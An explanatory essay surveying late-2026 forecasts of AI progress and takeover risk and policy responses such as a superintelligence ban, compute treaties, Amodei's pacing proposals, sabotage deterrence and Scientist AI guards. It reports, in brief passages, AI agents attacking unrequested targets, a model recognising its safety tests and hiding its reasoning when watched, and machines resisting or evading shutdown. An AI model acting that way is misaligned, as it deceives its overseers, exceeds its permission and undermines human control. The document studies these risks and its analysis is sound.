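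The panel's main advantage is that the institute can repeat its questions, which lets outsiders see how opinion changes without having to allow for a new question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, in which the institute again asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question it had first asked in the summer of 2025.

### The revisions of late 2026

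The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because the group had improved its model. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* changed little.

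Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that could automate AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Members of the group also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and cited METR's findings as their most important evidence. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November.

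Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who changed their forecasts so much because of one assessment had ignored what the companies had been saying for months. The forecasts may also have moved too far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released richer data on its own models in November and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. Forecasters who started with OpenAI's figures would have had much less reason to bring the date forward.

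Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column that someone would be able to ask the system for a better version of itself and leave it to do the work.

Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and even the American president could not stop them. According to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the risk at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real risk was much lower and said that any number was a subjective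 opinion.

In September he had given a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In the second lecture he said that over the previous two months he had raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from one-half to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in. He pointed to mathematics, where he thought AI had achieved more in October than in the previous decade, and to paid freelance projects, where AI's success rate had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

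Christiano thinks machine learning, which resembles mathematics in some ways, could see similar gains, though he acknowledged that it is messier and needs more computing power (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon*, 2026). The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of his argument, because testing an idea for a better model can take far more time and computing power than checking a proof.

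Forbes Australia reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who introduced the lectures, said superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Others give even higher estimates than Christiano. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no date attached, and a reported 70% within three years from OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would not be meaningful.

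### Researchers who disagree

Gary Marcus accepts that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but he sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejected the timeline in *AI 2027* but agreed that unaligned AI could be the last technology humanity builds.

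Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text and not from the physical world. He also thinks machines will not want to dominate people unless someone builds that desire into them. The mathematical results of 2026 went well beyond what many sceptics thought language models could do, but they are a poor test of LeCun's claim about the physical world. His second claim is harder to accept, since a machine may resist shutdown simply to finish a task.

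There are other reasons to doubt a runaway intelligence explosion. As Mother Jones points out, recent progress came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in real-world data than in test scores. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to putting a probability on doom. The article, which claims no special expertise in AI, proposes examining each path to disaster and looking for ordinary measures that could block it. That is sensible, but a government deciding how much to spend on those measures still has to judge how likely the disaster is.

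### The American public

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high.

The poll's participants did not join out of an interest in AI, so it represents its population far better than most expert surveys represent theirs. But it measured concern about AI in daily life, which includes lost jobs and faked videos, so we can't use it to estimate how many people expect machines to escape human control.

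### How much these opinions are worth

The late-2026 forecasts are less independent than their number suggests. If ten forecasters change their minds because of METR's assessment, their new forecasts add little to the evidence in that assessment. The forecasters also belong to a small social circle. Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra, as Mother Jones notes, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The forecasts may still be right, but if one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same way.

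Money could bias the forecasts in both directions. Clark's company sells the technology whose power he predicts, and Axios called its new research agenda partly a "positioning play". Gizmodo pointed out that alarm helps some safety organisations raise funds, though it thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. Commercial interest does not explain well why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Nor does it explain well the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun's company, for example, is developing an alternative to language models.

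Past forecasts have a mixed record. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He had a strong argument that such a machine was possible but little evidence about how long it would take. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that could still turn out to be right.

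Unlike Good, recent forecasters have had measurements to extrapolate, but many have erred in the opposite direction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kokotajlo did better with a five-year forecast he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it broadly right, though he predicted American chip controls about two years later than they arrived and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. A volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project wrote that assessment, but anyone can compare the original forecast with events.

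All these successes and failures concern forecasts of what AI can do and when. No forecaster can have a track record of predicting human extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction. Forecasts of AI capabilities therefore deserve more weight than estimates of extinction risk, and an expert who has been right about capabilities may have no special insight into that risk.

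## Proposals for what to do

Governments and companies have to choose policies before forecasters agree. The proposals range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to welcoming machines as humanity's successors. Readers can ask of each proposal what must be true for it to work, who must agree to it, how anyone would notice a breach, and what happens if it fails.

### A ban on superintelligence

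The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and stay in control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it (text reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter). More than 50,000 people signed. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

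Bannon and Rice agree on little else, but both could support the statement partly because it doesn't say how a ban would work. It includes no test for when a model counts as superintelligent, so a developer could sign it and still train its next model. If researchers stay as divided as Hinton and LeCun are now, they might never reach the scientific consensus needed to lift the ban.

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI supplied many of the missing details in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its main limits are on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022,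 so the treaty would ban a training run of that size.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform roughly 6 × 10^15 operations a second. They would pass the lower limit in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one, so trying to reach it with a small unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

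Inspectors would first determine whether the chips in a facility were running existing models or training new ones. Few companies make advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track, though owners could hide some of those already sold. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies.

The treaty can work only if building a superintelligence takes a lot of compute. Gundlach found that most past gains in efficiency depended on large training runs, which is evidence for this. But if efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then in three years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The countries could lower the limits in response, and the draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Policing research is much harder than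 counting chips, especially when AI does the research. An agent searching for a better training method runs an existing model, so an inspector who looked only for training runs would miss it.

A treaty against building superintelligence would need at least the United States and China to agree. If one cheated successfully, it might gain the lead that the other had joined the treaty to prevent. If both complied, people would give up the benefits a superintelligence might have brought, including cures for diseases. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's models, which they have barely begun to exploit. That makes the loss smaller, but not for people whose diseases only a better model could cure.

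The AI Futures Project has proposed a milder plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Semafor describes it in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years while they work out how to continue safely. Semafor's reviewer thought that current AI could bring years of economic growth even during a pause, but that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in its expectations of world leaders.

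### The Baruch Plan

World leaders failed a similar test in 1946. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have access to every country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

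The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and inspections later, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side had reason to fear the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone was secretly building a bomb, and the Soviet Union was in fact doing so. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet support.

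A treaty on superintelligence would be easier in one respect than a disarmament treaty, since no country would have to give up a weapon it already had. The order of the steps would still be difficult to agree on, because a freeze would preserve America's lead in chips and models.

Countries later agreed to a less ambitious plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the treaty and its inspections. That is a considerable success for nuclear weapons, because a country with a few bombs can be deterred from using them. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single exception would be enough to cause the disaster.

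### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

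Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need progressively wider agreement:

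| Step | Who must agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company separately | Anthropic had started, and OpenAI had agreed to some form of it |
| Companies in democracies adopt common safety standards and limits on speed | Rival companies, with help from their governments | A voluntary accord on safety controls, with no limit on speed |
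| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian states | At least Washington and Beijing | Steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

The evaluators' job is to notice breaches. They could see whether a company had started a training run early, which outsiders cannot. It is more doubtful that they could tell whether a model was safe. Rodriguez reports that one of OpenAI's Astra models recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Better access would not have helped much, because the testers lacked a method for determining whether the model was safe and OpenAI was free to ignore their doubts.

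Slowing down also helps only if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. Much of alignment work, such as retraining a model after a failed test, takes time. But if the field needs an idea that nobody is close to having, an extra year might help little.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The leading company does have the most to gain from common limits if they preserve everyone's position. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but not a reason to reject them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution than Amodei does, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that although Anthropic hopes its example will lead rivals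 to adopt better safety practices, its staying near the front also leads them to build superintelligence faster.

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, divide the case for this into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating their research, this would be seriously dangerous, and being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards automation but are less sure how dangerous it would be. They therefore propose preparing now and slowing down later if necessary. Once research automation passed an agreed threshold, companies would have to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

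In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose developing ways to verify agreements between rivals who distrust each other, since no such agreement is possible without verification. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to pull further ahead.

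### The September accord and its opponents

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's first essay. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. According to Mint's *Trump doubles down on AI push, speaks to Nvidia CEO*, Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" but also said people should proceed prudently.

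Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* reports that Huang argued the alarm had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He is right that the two often go together, since an agent that does what its user asks is both safer and easier to sell. But they conflict when a company has a new model ready and its testers need another two months. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and its shares fell 3.4% that day on fears of a slowdown.

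Trump objects that China would win. His objection would be strong if China were racing towards superintelligence and would not slow down in return, but there is little evidence that China is racing. Beijing was suspicious of the proposal too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate. Soviet diplomats made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

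On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor to check it again, and has a committee of independent directors make sure any problems get fixed.

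Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Outside auditors are better than none, but under the four layers they report to the company's own directors. If an auditor found a serious fault and the directors did nothing, the public might never hear of it. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

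### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under pacing, the government would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and he believes people can build it safely.

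A speed limit requires a way to measure speed. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions, and a company accused of breaking a limit could choose whichever estimate suited it. OpenAI has suggested a simpler measure, perplexity, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and a company could report it each time it finished the first stage of training. It would miss improvements made in later stages, which have produced a lot of recent progress.

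Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using that model for research on making models more capable. Amodei called the six weeks substantial, saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

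In December the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six-week delay. Such a small effect is plausible when only one company delays, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, its existing models still help its researchers, and its rivals have no reason to wait. Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead in six weeks with almost no change to when somebody builds a dangerous system. If every frontier developer had stopped for the same six weeks, the postponement would have been much closer to six weeks.

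Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October filing to sell shares. The newsletter concedes that lying in such a filing is legally risky, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is weaker, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Evaluators inside the company could check both promises if they were free to publish their findings.

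### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI development at Meta, published a warning on 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that people could keep control over either unconstrained recursive self-improvement or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He criticised colleagues who treat such a machine as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* adds that he thought a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

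The warning offered few alternatives. The most specific suggestion came from Wang's employer, Mark Zuckerberg, who wants every company to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers instead of improving its own AI. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check that more easily than a speed limit. But capping research at a share of compute is a weak restriction when total compute is growing. A company that cut research from 60% of its chips to 20%, then quadrupled its total number of chips, would be using a third more chips for research than before.

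Politicians took up the warning at once. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She has supported a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which could bind American companies but not foreign ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency. That would help only as long as a system could not copy itself elsewhere before being shut down.

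### Deterrence by sabotage

Wang had earlier helped write a plan that requires no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Wang, describes what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by hacking the project or damaging the power supply to its data centres. If every government expects this, none will try. The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

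Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing incentives that states already have and looking for ways to keep the resulting standoff stable. They deny that they are urging anyone to attack. Their plan has a great advantage over a treaty because a country doesn't have to trust its rivals, although it does have to be able to see what they are doing.

A missile launch is visible from space, but a laboratory that discovers a much better training method looks no different from outside. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025. Even good intelligence could mislead a government. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty large foreign AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency identifies 90% of the real bids but wrongly accuses 10% of the other projects. Of every 1,000 projects, it will identify 45 of the 50 real bids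 and wrongly accuse 95 of the other 950. If a government attacked every project on the agency's list, about two-thirds of its targets would not be real bids.

Sabotage might also gain little time. Around 2009 a computer worm, Stuxnet, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and Iran replaced them within about a year. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently, but argues that it has an advantage over racing, because two countries that threaten each other's projects both slow down. The worst danger comes if countries learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and a government would have to choose between accepting a rival's dominance and starting a war.

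The treaty's supporters face this problem too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty signed by every major power would at least make clear what counted as a violation, and inspectors could check a suspected site before anyone attacked it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, attributes the danger mainly to agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. It proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

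Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain observations and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions by combining the predictions of all the plausible theories, so its answers reflect its uncertainty. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas Scientist AI would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as evidence to be explained. The sentence might be true, or the writer might have been mistaken or lying.

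The plan assumes that a system can become very good at prediction without acquiring goals. That may be hard, because a good scientist chooses which experiment to do next, and choosing experiments is a kind of action. The plan also assumes that users won't turn the system into an agent. Anyone could do so by writing a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries it out, and outsiders would not notice.

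Competition is probably the greater obstacle. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat systems that only answer questions, because an agent does the job itself and can learn from trying things. The market so far supports his argument. Companies pay for agents that write and test code, and a system that only explained how to write it would leave them with most of the work.

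Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guard for agents. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Each company could add the guard to agents it already sells, without waiting for its rivals. The limit would have to be very strict. If a guard allows actions with up to a 0.1% chance of disaster, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions just below that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). The guard would also have to understand the agent's plans well enough to judge them, a difficulty that weak overseers had in the debate experiments.

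### The case for going ahead

If superintelligence would save lives, every proposal to wait would lose some of them. About 170,000 people die each day. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people afraid of superintelligence, examined this loss of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of their condition, because everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine.

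Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life success would bring:

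| Average years of life left after success | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

The inequality compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but the same reasoning can favour a short delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so existing people would lose roughly that share of the benefit from a year's delay. If the risk is 10% now, a year's delay is worthwhile when it brings the risk below about 9.3%. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk by much more than that. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a well-used delay.

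Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. In 2003 he calculated that if all possible future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who gives future people even a small weight will accept far less risk than 97%. Many people alive now would also accept far less, because they care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing after they die.

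Going ahead needs nobody's agreement, so it is what happens when the other plans fail. It also means that a few companies would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Nobody could correct the mistake if the gamble went wrong.

Zuckerberg is more optimistic about going ahead. In an August essay quoted by Giella, he called superintelligence for everyone the best path because it would keep power balanced. His argument assumes that defending against a powerful AI is about as easy as attacking with one. That may become true for software, since developers can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. An engineered virus is harder to defend against, because one person could release it and billions would need protection.

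### Machines as successors

A few researchers think losing control would not be a failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture and do things people never could. He expected them to outcompete people and thought parents should be glad when their children surpass them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk in Shanghai that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it.

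In a 2025 interview, Sutton gave four reasons to expect succession: no single authority controls what humanity does, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. All four could be true without making succession desirable, and the first could stop being true if governments agreed on a treaty.

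People could welcome succession only if they believed that the machines' lives would be worth living, or at least that their achievements would be worth having. Nobody knows whether any machine has experiences. If the successors had none, people would have handed the world to machines for which nothing can go well or badly.

Moravec's comparison with parents and children also leaves out consent. Parents usually choose to have children, and they die of old age whether or not they have them. Machines might replace people against their will because of a decision by a few engineers. A free choice to hand over power would be different, but almost nobody is making it. Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Mowshowitz reported in December that OpenAI and many others had said the same.

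Mowshowitz adds that people who oppose handing control to AI still need a plan to prevent it. Even if a superintelligence did exactly what people asked, companies and governments that let it decide would outperform those that insisted on deciding for themselves. People who want to stay in charge would need rules that kept some decisions in human hands despite a substantial loss of money and power, and rival countries would have to accept the same losses.
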